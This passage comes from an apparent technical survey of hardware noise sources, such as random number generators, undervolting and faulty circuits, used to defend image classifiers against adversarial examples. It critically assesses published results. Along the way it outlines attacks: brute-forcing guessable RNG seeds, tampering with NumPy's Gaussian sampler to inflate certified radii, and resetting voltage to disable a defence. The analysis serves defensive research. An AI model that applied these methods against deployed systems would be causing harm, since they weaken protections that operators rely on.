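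The circuit also has to be present and working. On some AMD processors the built-in generator stopped working after the computer woke from sleep. Users reported the fault as early as 2014, but fixes came only in 2019. Dahiya and colleagues note that a developer cannot replay a run to check it, that a failing circuit can be hard to notice, and that the distribution of its output may shift with conditions outside the designer's control.

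An attacker can interfere with the circuit too. Yang, Fick and colleagues built a generator that sends three signal edges around a ring of logic gates and counts the laps until thermal noise makes two of the edges meet (*A 23Mb/s 23pJ/b Fully Synthesized True-Random-Number Generator*, 2014). When they injected noise into the power supply at exactly three times the ring's normal frequency, an unprotected version produced output in only 7% of its cycles. The bits it did produce still passed every randomness test, so a defence that relied on this circuit would have had to wait longer for its noise, but the noise would still have been random.

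### When a PRNG is enough

A pseudorandom number generator is enough for a noise defence if its output has the right distribution and its seed is secret and hard to guess. The network responds the same way to computed and physical noise, and an attacker who cannot work out the generator's state still has to average over the possible draws. A cryptographically secure generator gives the best assurance that the state stays hidden. With Mersenne Twister, an attacker who sees enough raw output can recover the state, although a vision model's labels and scores reveal far less than raw output does.

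A guessable seed removes the protection. Prabhu and colleagues found large differences in how the main machine-learning frameworks set seeds. Keras uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default. The version of Keras built into TensorFlow generates a number between 1 and a billion, and JAX leaves the choice to the user. TensorFlow Privacy, a library that adds noise to protect training data, seeds some of that noise from the system clock. If an attacker knows the start time to within ten seconds and the clock counts microseconds, only 10 million seeds are possible.

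The same weakness would let an attacker search for the seed of a noise defence. Suppose the attacker has the model, sees its scores for a known image, and knows how many random numbers the program has drawn since it started. They can run the image under each candidate seed and compare the scores. At 1 millisecond per pass, 10 million candidates take less than three hours. The attacker can then use PGD to target the exact noise that the next image will receive. A fixed seed is even worse on mass-produced boards, because an attacker can buy one board and learn the noise sequence of all of them.

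### Tampered generators

An attacker who can alter the random number generator does not need to guess the seed. Dahiya and colleagues tested such an attack on randomised smoothing, which calculates its certified radius from how often noisy copies of an image get the most common label. The certificate is valid only if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Weaker or lopsided noise can make the copies agree more often, so the defender calculates too large a radius.

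The attacks modified PCG64, NumPy's default random number generator. NumPy converts each 64-bit output into a Gaussian number by the Ziggurat method, which divides the bell curve into 256 pieces of equal area. Eight bits choose the piece, one sets the sign, and the other 55 set the position within the piece. One attack flipped the sign bit to make negative values positive. Another changed the eight bits that choose the piece, which moved values closer to zero. The table shows the strongest and mildest versions of each, tested on 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy passes per image. The radius results cover only images whose predicted class stayed the same. The last column gives the p-value of a test for Gaussian shape on 5,000 samples, where a value below 0.01 would normally raise suspicion.

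| Attack | Images with radius more than doubled | Largest increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign bit, strongest | 18% | 81× | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Sign bit, mildest | 5% | 18× | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Piece bits, strongest | 16% | 41× | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Piece bits, mildest | 4% | 6× | 0.045 |

The version of the attack that achieved the 81-fold increase decisively failed the test for Gaussian shape, although Dahiya and colleagues emphasise both that increase and how hard the attacks are to detect. Only the mildest change to the piece bits passed. The 81-fold figure also comes from an image that had almost no certified radius before the attack. The procedure can certify a radius of at most 0.80 at these settings, so the correct radius for that image was at most 0.01.

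The standard NIST tests, which examine raw bits, were less sensitive. For the mildest version of each attack, the pass rate dropped clearly only with samples of more than 100,000 bits, although NIST recommends a minimum of 100 bits for the most sensitive of these tests. Real attackers have altered generators. The US National Security Agency put a backdoor into Dual EC DRBG, which the security company RSA made the default generator in one of its cryptographic libraries.

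For the frameworks that Prabhu and colleagues studied, no developer reports running the generators through a full set of statistical tests. Their own tool, RNGGuard, replaces unsafe random-number calls in PyTorch while a program runs. Enforcing safe seeds added about 0.008 milliseconds to a call that generates 1,000 Gaussian numbers. Testing the output as well raised the time per call from 0.016 to 1.6 milliseconds. RNGGuard's tests would probably catch only crude tampering, because they check 100 values at a time and the mildest attack by Dahiya and colleagues passed a test on 5,000.

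In *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a malicious software package replaces the function that draws Gaussian numbers with one that returns numbers chosen by the attacker. In all 100 trials, image generators with unchanged weights then exactly reproduced a picture the attacker had chosen. The same replacement could switch off a noise defence by returning zeros. The paper's countermeasure loads 50 million numbers from a quantum generator into memory, which takes about 400 MB, and passes them to the model directly. The protection seems to come from bypassing the compromised function, so numbers from a trusted PRNG should work equally well. An image generator needs only about 16,000 random numbers for a 512 × 512 picture, but adding noise to 640 × 640 colour video would use up all 50 million in 1.4 seconds.

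### How many random bits a camera needs

A 640 × 640 colour image, a common input size for detectors, has 1,228,800 values. At 16 bits per value and 30 fps, noise on all of them requires

640 × 640 × 3 × 16 × 30 ≈ 0.59 Gbit/s

Noise on a single activation array with 320 × 320 positions and 32 channels requires

320 × 320 × 32 × 16 × 30 ≈ 1.57 Gbit/s

At 30 frames per second, adding noise to all 11 million weights of a ResNet-18 would take about 5.3 Gbit/s of random bits, and every extra pass per frame would add the same amount. Random resizing and padding chooses one of 12,528 patterns, which takes only about 14 bits per frame, or 420 bits per second.

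The fastest published TRNG compared here could meet the first two demands. Mathew, Srinivasan and colleagues (2012), in *2.4 Gbps, 7 mW All-Digital PVT-Variation Tolerant True Random Number Generator*, describe an Intel circuit that balances two connected inverters at a point where thermal noise determines which way they tip. It produces one bit per clock cycle, or 2.4 Gbit/s, and draws 7 milliwatts. The ring generator by Yang and colleagues is about a hundred times slower, at 23.16 Mbit/s, and draws 0.54 milliwatts, or 23 picojoules (pJ) per bit. Maicke, Arzate and colleagues (2023), in *Magnetic Tunnel Junction Random Number Generators Applied to Dynamically Tuned Probability Trees*, list the ring generator's rate as 231.6 Mbit/s, but this must be a misprint, because at that rate the measured power would give only 2.3 pJ per bit.

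Newer designs fall between these two in speed. *An energy and area efficient, all digital entropy source* (Peetermans and Verbauwhede, 2022) reports up to 298 Mbit/s and, at best, 1.46 pJ per bit. *TuRaN* (2022) describes a generator that reads memory at too low a voltage and uses the resulting random errors. The generator reaches 1.81 Gbit/s at 110 pJ per bit. The next table shows how many copies of each circuit would meet the 1.57 Gbit/s demand, and how much power they would draw.

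| Generator | Rate | Energy per bit | Copies needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathew and colleagues | 2.4 Gbit/s | 2.9 pJ | 1 | 5 mW |
| *TuRaN* | 1.81 Gbit/s | 110 pJ | 1 | 173 mW |
| Peetermans and Verbauwhede | 0.298 Gbit/s | 1.46 pJ | 6 | 2 mW |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.023 Gbit/s | 23 pJ | 68 | 37 mW |

A separate chip may not keep up either. The quantum generator in *A High Speed Integrated Quantum Random Number Generator* (2021) delivers 400 Mbit/s, which is too slow even for noise on the image alone. Each 16-bit noise value may also need more than 16 random bits. One circuit for Gaussian noise, discussed below, takes in 64 random bits per clock cycle to produce 16-bit values, which would multiply the demand for raw bits by a factor of two to four.

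### Energy, data movement and access

Random numbers take little energy to generate if they come from a dedicated circuit. Even 173 milliwatts is less than 2% of the power of a 10-watt board. Converting the bits to Gaussian numbers takes more energy than producing them in an efficient TRNG, but the amount is still small. *Spintronic Bayesian Hardware Driven by Stochastic Magnetic Domain Wall Dynamics* (2025) estimates 119 to 229 pJ for one 8-bit Gaussian number, most of it for the logarithm and square root. For the activation array, which needs 98 million numbers per second, that is between 12 and 23 milliwatts.

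Generating random numbers in software takes far more energy. *Superparamagnetic and Stochastic-Write Magnetic Tunnel Junctions for High-Speed True Random Number Generation* (2025) gives about 30 nanojoules per bit for a pseudorandom number generator on an ordinary processor and 3 nanojoules on a graphics processor. At 1.57 Gbit/s, that would be 47 watts on the ordinary processor and 4.7 watts on the graphics processor. These figures are probably too high for a well-written program, because the paper's per-bit figures are for a stream of about 1 Gbit/s. At that rate, 30 nanojoules per bit is 30 watts, which looks like the power of a whole processor busy with one stream.

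Timings are a better guide to the burden on a board. Prabhu and colleagues measured 0.016 milliseconds to generate 1,000 Gaussian numbers in PyTorch on the main processor. At that speed, generating noise would take 20 milliseconds per frame for the image and 52 for the activation array, while a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. Larger batches should take less time per number, because each measurement includes the fixed time needed to make a call, but a small board's processor would be slower. A graphics processor can spread the work over many cores and generate the noise where the network will use it.

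Moving the noise takes little memory bandwidth if the system does it in large blocks. The larger demand, 1.57 Gbit/s, is 197 megabytes per second, and even small boards can move several gigabytes per second through memory. Reading a TRNG register by register is much harder. If each read returns 32 bits, the program has to complete 49 million reads per second, or one every 20 nanoseconds, and reading from a peripheral circuit often takes longer. On a finished board, the main obstacle is therefore getting the numbers out of the generator, even if the generator itself is fast enough.

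Using the TRNG only to seed a PRNG removes this obstacle. A fresh 256-bit seed for every frame requires 7,680 bits per second, and the slow generator by Yang and colleagues can produce one seed in 11 microseconds. A program could also read a single seed at start-up without using the TRNG again. The PRNG still has to compute all the noise, and the defence now depends on the PRNG's algorithm as well as on the seed. A cryptographically secure PRNG would be the safest choice, but PyTorch supports only one, torchcsprng, and Prabhu and colleagues note that it was last updated in 2021.

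### Random numbers as a memory bottleneck

Zhao, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Memory Perspective for Probabilistic Trustworthy AI*, argue that the supply of random numbers is becoming a limit on the speed of chips, much as memory already is. They call this limit the "entropy wall". Let α be the share of data accesses that need a random number, β_rand the rate at which the chip can generate such numbers, and β_data the rate at which it can read stored data. The combined rate β follows from

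1/β = α/β_rand + (1 − α)/β_data

Zhao and colleagues put the best generators at about 1 billion samples per second per square millimetre of chip, and on-chip memory at more than 100 billion bytes per second for the same area. If memory is 100 times as fast as the generator, the formula gives half the normal data rate when 1% of accesses are for random numbers, and 9% of the normal rate when 10% are.

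The formula adds the two times, so it applies to a chip that stops reading data while it generates random numbers. The Intel circuit needs 22 milliseconds to produce one frame's noise for the activation array. A network that waits for this noise loses two thirds of the time between frames. If the circuit instead fills a buffer while the network processes the previous frame, the network doesn't have to wait. The entropy wall is therefore a more serious problem for defences that perturb every weight, because they use random numbers about as fast as they read data. Noise added only to the image is a small part of a large detector's memory traffic. Zhao and colleagues propose generating the random values inside the memory itself.

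### DINAR: noise computed in advance

*DINAR* (Ganesan, Karyofyllis and colleagues, 2023) stores a precomputed table of Gaussian noise in external memory, next to the network's weights, instead of generating the noise on the chip. While the network runs, a small generator picks random positions in the table, and the chip loads the noise for the next layer while it computes the current one. The design is meant for small accelerators that have no general-purpose processor to compute noise. Ganesan (2024) later presented the design as AESIR in *Secure and Private Machine Learning in Hardware*.

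The paper's abstract reports 23 times less area and 40 times less energy than generating the noise on the chip, but these savings apply to training with differential privacy, which adds noise throughout the network. To defend against adversarial examples, Ganesan and colleagues added noise only before the last layer. The table gives the overhead relative to an accelerator without noise.

| Use | Area: DINAR | Area: on-chip generator | Energy: DINAR | Energy: on-chip generator |
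|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private training | 0.4% | 9.38% | 0.2% | 8.15% |
| Adversarial defence | 0.26% | 8.05% | <0.1% | 0.2% |

For the adversarial defence, the area saving is even larger, at about 31 times, but the energy saving hardly matters because the on-chip generator adds only 0.2% to energy use. All the figures come from modelling and from circuit synthesis in a 65-nanometre process, not from a manufactured chip.

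A small table also limits the randomness. Accuracy on clean and attacked images held up with as few as 128 stored noise vectors. An attacker who obtains the table can compute the exact average gradient over all 128, avoiding the sampling error that normally makes EOT computationally demanding. Ganesan and colleagues tested the defence with the fast gradient sign method and PGD at 8/255 and report no attack of this kind.

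The same idea would work in software on a finished board, with a larger table. A table of about 2.5 million 16-bit values takes up 5 MB, and reading it from a random starting position gives 1.2 million different noise patterns for a 640 × 640 colour image. Each frame then needs only about 20 random bits to choose the position, and a PRNG can gradually replace the values in the table when the processor is idle.

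## Lowering the supply voltage to cause random errors

Undervolting, also called voltage over-scaling, means running a chip below its safe supply voltage without slowing its clock. Some calculations then finish too late and come out wrong. A defence that relies on these errors needs no random number generator, because the noise arises in the arithmetic, and the chip draws less power. It is difficult to produce enough errors to change the network's behaviour without producing so many that it classifies at random or the chip stops responding.

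### Power, delay and errors

The power that a digital chip draws has two parts:

P = a·C·V²·f + V·I

Here V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, C is the capacitance of the circuits, and a is the fraction of that capacitance charged in each clock cycle. The first term is dynamic power, which the chip uses to switch its transistors. The second is the power lost to the current I, which leaks through transistors even when they are idle. Dynamic power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 20% reduces it by 36%.

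A lower voltage also makes transistors switch more slowly. *Faults That Fortify* gives the delay t of a logic gate as

t ∝ V / (V − V₀)ᵏ

where V₀ is the threshold voltage at which a transistor turns on and k is typically between 1 and 2. In every clock cycle, signals travel through chains of gates and have to reach the end before the next tick, a time 1/f later. If a signal arrives late, the chip stores an unfinished result. Take V₀ = 0.35 volts and k = 1.3 as an example. Going from 850 to 820 millivolts (mV) slows a gate by about 5%, but going from 570 to 540 mV slows it by about 15%. Errors therefore set in abruptly, and a common approximation has their probability growing exponentially as the remaining margin shrinks. The longest chains fail first, which is why multiplication is more vulnerable than addition.

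### Safe, critical and crash regions

Manufacturers set the voltage well above what most chips need, to allow for heat, ageing and differences in production. Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, measured this margin on three identical boards running five image classifiers. The classifiers lost no accuracy as the voltage was lowered from the normal 850 mV to an average of 570 mV (the safe region). Between 570 and 540 mV (the critical region), accuracy fell quickly to chance level. Below 540 mV the chips stopped responding. With the clock slowed from 333 to 200 MHz, the networks ran at 540 mV without losing accuracy, which is consistent with late signals causing the errors.

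*Exceeding Conservative Limits* (2020) reports the same three regions for the memory supply of four older boards. Their limits differed slightly, even between two boards of the same model.

Most of the energy saving comes from the safe region. At 570 mV, the chips in the first study did 2.6 times as many operations per watt as at 850 mV, with no errors. The critical region added another 43%. An undefended network could also get the saving from the safe region if its owner gave up the safety margin. An undervolting defence should therefore be compared with an undefended chip at its lowest safe voltage. The papers that propose such defences instead use the factory setting as their baseline.

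### Correcting and detecting attacks on an FPGA

Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues (2021) proposed using these errors as a defence in *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*. As far as they knew, they were the first to do so. To calibrate each chip, the manufacturer lowers the voltage step by step while the chip runs a self-test, and records the fault rate at each voltage. The system can then pick a voltage that gives roughly the desired fault rate.

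The next stage adapts the network to the chip. Faults tend to occur in the same circuits of a given chip, and many accelerators always assign the same part of a network to the same circuits, so a network can learn to work around the faults. Majumdar and colleagues fine-tune it on less than 0.6% of the training images, running the forward pass at low voltage and the backward pass at normal voltage so that errors do not corrupt the weight updates. In their preferred version, called distillation, the training targets are a network's class probabilities instead of single labels, which also indicates which other classes an image resembles.

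To correct adversarial misclassifications, the chip runs the fine-tuned network once at low voltage and accepts its label. To detect adversarial images, it also runs the original network at normal voltage and flags the image if the two labels differ.

The table gives results for VGG16 on ImageNet, averaged here over ten attacks with equal weight. In these tests, a fault flips half the bits of a value.

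| Version | Clean images handled correctly | Attacks detected | Attacks corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undervolting only | 77.4% | 91.8% | 18.1% |
| With ordinary fine-tuning | 93.0% | 87.1% | 51.4% |
| With distillation | 89.9% | 92.4% | 52.4% |

The errors alone corrected fewer than one in five attacks. Most of the correction appeared only after fine-tuning, and may come partly from the new weights. The attacker had made the images for the original network, and attacks that stop just past the decision boundary often fail on a slightly different network. Running the fine-tuned network at normal voltage would show how much the errors contribute, but the comparison doesn't include that case. The full version corrected 38% of DeepFool images but only 10% of those from the one-step fast gradient sign method.

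Detection works better, but the full version misclassifies or falsely flags about 10% of clean images, which is about three per second at 30 fps. On CIFAR-10, with a different network, the average detection rate was 77%.

### The missing errors

Majumdar and colleagues planned to produce the faults by undervolting a ZCU104 board, which combines an FPGA with ordinary processor cores. Between 0.660 and 0.648 volts, where errors should have appeared, the program that schedules the network's computations kept crashing. It runs on the processor cores, which the researchers think share a voltage supply with the FPGA circuits. The researchers instead inserted random bit flips into the accelerator's 256 multiply-and-add units.

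The robustness results come from a software simulation on a desktop processor, which is even further removed from a real undervolted chip than the FPGA is. The simulation closely matched the FPGA on how clean accuracy falls as the fault rate rises, but the FPGA errors in that comparison were also artificial. The match shows that the software imitates the inserted bit flips well. It is still not known whether either resembles the faults of a chip running on too little voltage.

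The energy figures were measured on the board. One pass used 71.6% of the normal energy at 0.660 volts and 67.0% at 0.652 volts, so correction saves about 30%. Detection adds a pass at normal voltage, which brings the total to between 167% and 172%. But 0.660 volts is the upper edge of the critical region, and lowering the voltage that far already saves 28%. Compared with an undefended network at that voltage, correction saves at most 6%, and detection roughly doubles the energy even if the reference pass also runs at 0.660 volts. The scheduler kept crashing in the range that includes the measured voltages, so the board could not have run the defence reliably at any of them.

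### A fixed pattern of faults

If the faults recur in the same places, the defence behaves more like a secret variant of the network than like fresh noise, and the attacker doesn't have to prepare for new random errors on every image. Majumdar and colleagues argue that the secrecy is enough because every chip has its own pattern of faults. They tested two attackers who knew about the defence. One added random noise to the network while computing the perturbation, and the other had full control of a different chip of the same kind.

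At a fault rate of 0.2%, the defence detected 88% of images from the first attacker and 81% from the second. At 2%, it detected all images from both, but only about 80% of clean images came through correctly. Both attackers used the L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which goes well past the decision boundary only with a special setting. The tests don't cover an attacker who aims for a confident mistake, which is how earlier attackers evaded feature squeezing. They also don't cover an attacker who optimises one perturbation against many simulated chips at once, or one who queries the target chip itself. A fixed fault pattern makes attacking by query easier, because repeated queries would give consistent answers.

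### SecureVolt

Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2023), in *SecureVolt*, rely on faults that change from one run to the next. They looked for these faults on an Intel i7-5557U processor running at 2.2 GHz, using a control register to lower the voltage from software in steps of about 1 mV while the processor repeated the same integer multiplication. Wrong results appeared when the voltage was 103 to 145 mV below normal. The wrong bits varied between runs, and multiplying the same pair of numbers sometimes gave the correct answer. The faults never changed the lowest eight bits or the sign. Addition, subtraction, shifts and bitwise operations produced no faults.

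The fault rate was extremely sensitive to voltage:

| Reduction in voltage | Multiplications until the first fault |
|---|---|
| 107 mV | about 1 billion |
| 108 mV | about 100 million |
| 109 mV | about 10 million |
| 112 mV | about 1 million |
| 115 mV | about 100,000 |

Islam and colleagues conclude that the faults are controllable, because lowering the voltage always produces more of them. However, the voltage must be set very precisely, since a change of 8 mV changes the fault rate by a factor of 10,000.

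They inserted faults into the convolutions of PyTorch models on an ordinary server, at rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ per multiplication, rather than running the networks on the undervolted processor. The next table shows accuracy under two attacks at the two most useful fault rates. Both attacks are L2 versions, and without faults they reduced accuracy to 10% or less. HopSkipJump is a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label.

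| Network | Clean, no faults | Clean, 10⁻⁵ | Clean, 10⁻⁴ | Carlini–Wagner, 10⁻⁵ | Carlini–Wagner, 10⁻⁴ | HopSkipJump, 10⁻⁵ | HopSkipJump, 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 98.7% | 96.1% | 85.3% | 42.0% | 82.5% | 35.3% | 81.6% |
| AlexNet | 87.5% | 84.8% | 75.6% | 81.1% | 24.8% | 79.6% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 71.0% | 69.8% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 11.3% | 38.3% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.7% | 77.7% | 71.8% | 73.6% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 61.6% |
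| VGG-16 | 71.5% | 70.1% | 54.2% | 68.3% | 37.5% | 68.0% | 49.2% |

The paper reports that networks lose between 1.4 and 2.9 points of clean accuracy at their most robust fault rates. The figures in the table match this range for AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The 2.7-point loss reported for LeNet-5 is for a fault rate of 10⁻⁵, but the network is far more robust to the Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump attacks at 10⁻⁴, where it loses 13.4 points. ResNet-18 resists Carlini–Wagner at 10⁻⁵ and HopSkipJump at 10⁻⁴, but neither rate protects it against both.

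According to Islam and colleagues, LeNet-5 needs more faults because it has few convolutional layers. The number of multiplications probably matters too. At a fault rate of 10⁻⁵, LeNet-5's roughly 0.4 million multiplications per image produce about four faults, while ResNet-50's roughly 4 billion produce about 40,000. A designer would have to find the right voltage for each network as well as for each chip.

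### Why white-box attacks did worse

The defended networks were generally more accurate under white-box attack than under black-box attack, although a white-box attacker knows more. Islam and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, and argue that the faults disturb the gradient in every step of a white-box attack, whereas a black-box attacker never uses the internal values and notices the faults only when they change the output.

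That describes gradient masking, but the paper reports no EOT attack. The researchers ran each experiment ten times and averaged the accuracy, which makes the measurement steadier but does not help the attacker. A simpler attack might also work. Only one multiplication in 100,000 is wrong, so the fault-free network should give a good gradient, which the attacker could use to push the image further past the boundary.

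Other results also suggest that the attacks were too weak. AlexNet kept about 83% accuracy against L∞ PGD, an attack that normally fools it almost every time, compared with 84.8% on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the defended network was slightly less accurate on Carlini–Wagner images made for the fault-free network (77.1%) than on images made for the defended network itself (81.1%). In the linear model of the first section, noise can undo at most half of the successful attacks. Undoing many more requires either a decision boundary that curves strongly around the attacked images or attacks that don't account for the noise.

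### Which operations really fail

The simulation assumes that the multiplications in a neural network fail as integer multiplications did on the Intel chip. Kogler, Gruss and Schwarz (2022) cast doubt on this in *Minefield*. They tested 1,258 instruction variants on five Intel processors at reduced voltage and found faults in only 12 distinct instructions. Ordinary integer multiplication failed most often. The other eleven include instructions for encryption, bitwise logic and a square root, but none for floating-point multiplication or for multiplying several numbers at once.

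A neural network on a processor does nearly all its arithmetic with those missing instructions. Programs use ordinary integer multiplication for other purposes, such as working out where in memory a value is stored. A fault there could make the program read the wrong data or crash, rather than add noise to the activations. The i7-5557U is older than the chips that Kogler and colleagues tested, so its floating-point units might behave differently, but Islam and colleagues did not test those units.

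### Power savings in SecureVolt

The paper's power figures come from another source, a simulated multiply-and-add circuit in a 45-nanometre process. The power saving rose from 10% at 0.95 volts to 41% at 0.76 volts, close to what the V² rule gives for a normal voltage of 1 volt.

The real processor would save less. The voltages listed in the paper imply that its normal supply was a little under 1 volt. Lowering it by 115 mV, which gives a fault rate of about 10⁻⁵, would save roughly 22% of dynamic power. Lowering it by 103 mV, where faults had barely begun, would already save 20%. As on the FPGA, the extra reduction that produces the faults adds very little to the saving.

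### Sending errors to chosen neurons

An accelerator contains many processing elements, small units of identical design that do the arithmetic, and at the same low voltage some make more errors than others. *NANI* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) assigns neurons that tolerate noise well to the error-prone units and sensitive neurons to the reliable ones. This resembles the defence by Liu and colleagues that perturbs only unimportant activations, except that the noise here comes from weak circuits.

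Wang and colleagues report that their FPGA implementation of NANI corrected 74% of adversarial examples and used 33% less energy, with a negligible loss of accuracy on clean images. Majumdar and colleagues had a lower correction rate, roughly 52%, and a similar energy saving, though the two studies may have used different attacks and networks.

This method requires more knowledge of the chip than the earlier ones. Someone has to measure every processing element, and the software has to assign each neuron to an element. Developers can control this assignment in FPGA designs, but not on the closed accelerators found on many finished boards. A stable assignment also helps attackers, because anyone who obtained the map of a chip's weak units could simulate its faults and average over any remaining randomness.

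### Undervolting only during training

*Faults That Fortify* (August 2026), which shares two authors with *SecureVolt*, instead lowers the voltage of a graphics processor while it trains the network. The finished network then runs at normal voltage, without faults.

LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3 were trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 using an RTX 3090 at the lowest voltage at which training still finished reliably. The clock stayed at 1,980 MHz.

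| Network | Normal voltage | Lowered voltage | Power saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 1.031 V | 0.806 V | 38.8% |
| VGG-6 | 1.031 V | 0.837 V | 33.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 1.031 V | 0.806 V | 38.8% |

The savings were probably calculated from the V² rule, since they match it to within 0.2 percentage points and the paper describes no power measurement. A real graphics card also uses power for memory, fans and leakage, so the saving for the whole card would be smaller.

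Under a 100-step PGD attack, the networks trained at low voltage were more accurate than those trained normally, at every budget where either kept any accuracy, both with and without adversarial training. The difference was smallest for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three. The finished network is deterministic, so random noise cannot disrupt the attack, which makes this test more reliable than the ones for *SecureVolt*.

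The paper's suggested explanation, that tiny errors add up over millions of training steps, is harder to accept. The researchers had to repeat a multiplication of two arrays a billion times to see any errors. Nearly all the flipped bits were in the mantissa, the part of a floating-point number that holds its digits, and far fewer were in the exponent, which sets its size. Errors in the mantissa are usually small. Training already contains much larger random variation, because each step uses a different small batch of images. The paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated training runs, so it is hard to rule out that the gap reflects ordinary differences between runs.

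### What the GPU result means for defences in use

The same study found that a trained network was almost equally accurate at normal and reduced voltage, because the faults were too few and too small to change its answers. Undervolting this graphics processor would therefore probably do little to disturb an attack during inference. The tests already used the lowest stable voltage, so lowering it further is not a solution.

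Real faults can affect inference on other chips. On the FPGAs that Salami and colleagues tested, accuracy fell to the level of guessing before the chips stopped responding, so there is a voltage range in which they still run but make errors that reduce accuracy. Number formats may explain part of the difference. Those FPGAs used 8-bit integers, and flipping a high bit of an integer changes its value greatly.

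The claims for inference-time defences therefore depend on the chip. They are plausible on FPGAs, provided the control circuits keep working. On Intel processors, the faults measured so far affect instructions that neural networks hardly use for their main arithmetic. Majumdar et al. and Islam et al. both chose the size and frequency of the faults. Flipping half the bits of a value is far more drastic than the faults observed on the graphics processor.

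### Keeping the fault rate steady

Even when undervolting produces useful faults, the system has to keep the voltage within a narrow range. In the FPGA study, the critical region between the lowest safe voltage and the crash voltage was 30 mV wide on average. Across the three boards, the lowest safe voltage varied by 31 mV and the crash voltage by 18 mV. A setting that produces a moderate number of faults on one board could produce none on another or crash it, so every chip needs its own calibration. Kogler and colleagues also found differences between the cores of one processor, and one of their two i7-6700K chips never produced a fault.

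Temperature also affects how far the voltage can be lowered before errors appear, and the direction of the effect depends on the chip. Salami and colleagues varied the temperature of their FPGAs between 34 and 52 °C and found that warmer chips made fewer errors. *SUIT* (Juffinger, Kalinin and colleagues, 2024) reports the reverse for an Intel i9-9900K, which tolerated a reduction of 90 mV at 50 °C but only 55 mV at 88 °C. Heat lowers the threshold voltage, which speeds transistors up, but it also makes charge move less easily through them, which slows them down. The first effect tends to be stronger at very low voltages, such as the FPGA's 570 mV, and the second at around 1 volt.

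A 35 mV shift is several times the 8 mV that changed the fault rate 10,000-fold on the i7-5557U. If the two processors are similarly sensitive, a camera that warms up in the sun could go from almost no faults to a crash at the same voltage. Islam and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the voltage to the temperature, which means calibrating each chip across temperatures as well as voltages.

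The clock frequency also has to stay fixed or be added to that table. Kogler and colleagues tested one i9-9900K core that produced its first fault at a reduction of 244 mV when running at 2 GHz, but at 154 mV at 3 GHz. Many boards change the clock automatically to save power or limit heat.

The calibration goes out of date as the chip ages. Juffinger and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 15% over ten years of continuous operation above 100 °C, and estimate that the i9-9900K needs a margin of 137 mV to allow for it. Most chips run cooler and age more slowly, but a few millivolts of drift would upset a defence that depends on a specific fault rate, so a device in the field would have to recalibrate itself periodically.

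### Getting control of the voltage

*Lower Voltage for Higher Security*, the conference version of *SecureVolt*, describes the method as requiring no changes to software or hardware, but it does require a way to set the voltage, which many boards lack. Salami and colleagues note that FPGA makers follow no common standard and that some boards, such as the Zedboard, have no voltage control. Their own board has 26 separate supply lines that software can adjust over a power-management connection. Even there, a single line feeds the arithmetic units, the logic and the wiring between them, so lowering its voltage can cause errors in the control circuits as well as the multipliers. Majumdar and colleagues had to attach an external controller.

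Desktop and server processors differ in how much control they give over supply voltage. Juffinger and colleagues could not undervolt an Intel Xeon Silver 4208 at all. On AMD processors, they used a start-up firmware setting that changes the voltage in steps of 3 to 5 mV. On a chip as sensitive as the i7-5557U, one such step could change the fault rate tenfold.

Software can change the voltage fast enough for video on processors that allow it. The i9-9900K took about 350 microseconds to return to its normal voltage. If both voltage changes took that long, a detector that runs one normal and one undervolted pass on each frame would lose about 0.7 milliseconds per frame, or 2% of the time available at 30 fps.

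Intel has since blocked this method on many of its processors. In 2019, several research groups showed that an attacker with administrator rights could lower the voltage to cause errors inside SGX, a protected area meant to keep data safe even from the operating system. The best-known of these attacks is Plundervolt. Intel (2019) rated the problem as high severity and listed the sixth to tenth generations of its Core processors as affected. Intel's remedy was a firmware update that locks the voltage to its default settings. The i7-5557U used for *SecureVolt* is a fifth-generation processor and is not on the list.

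The vulnerability exists only when SGX is switched on, and Kogler and colleagues report complaints from users who had lowered the voltage to keep their computers cool. Some online guides recommend going back to the older firmware. A security product that required this would reopen the vulnerability that the update fixed.

An attacker who takes over the operating system could also disable the defence by returning the chip to its normal voltage, which would remove the noise. A check of the model files would not detect this, because the model and its software would be unchanged.

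## Noise from memory cells, analogue chips and approximate arithmetic

Undervolted arithmetic is one of several ways a chip can produce its own noise. Memory cells lose bits at low voltage, analogue chips compute with currents that fluctuate, and some digital multipliers are inexact by design. Engineers first accepted these errors to save energy or chip area. Researchers have since tested whether the errors also disrupt adversarial examples.

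### Fresh, fixed and input-determined errors

Hardware errors differ in whether they repeat when the network processes the same image again, on the same chip or on another. Fresh noise changes on every run. Fixed noise stays the same on one chip but differs between chips, because it comes from small manufacturing variations or from how the weights were written to the chip. Input-determined errors depend only on the numbers entering a circuit, so every chip of that design makes the same errors on the same image.

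| Kind of error | Same image, same chip | Same image, another chip | How an attacker can adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Changes | Changes | Average over many draws |
| Fixed per chip | Stays the same | Changes | Measure the target chip, or average over many chips |
| Input-determined | Stays the same | Stays the same | Simulate the circuit, or buy one |

This difference affects the first section's estimate of how far an attacker can raise the expected loss, ε‖E[g]‖₁, because the average E is taken only over noise the attacker cannot find out. If all the noise is fixed and the attacker has measured the chip, there is nothing to average over, and the attack can reach the full ε‖g‖₁, as it would on a network without noise. The same is true of errors determined by the input, and for these the attacker doesn't need access to the target.

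Fixed noise can still stop an attacker who has no access to the chip, but it doesn't make an attack more likely to fail as more frames are captured. A patch that works on 90% of chips would keep working on the cameras that contain them, frame after frame, as long as the scene hardly changes.

### Hybrid memory at low voltage

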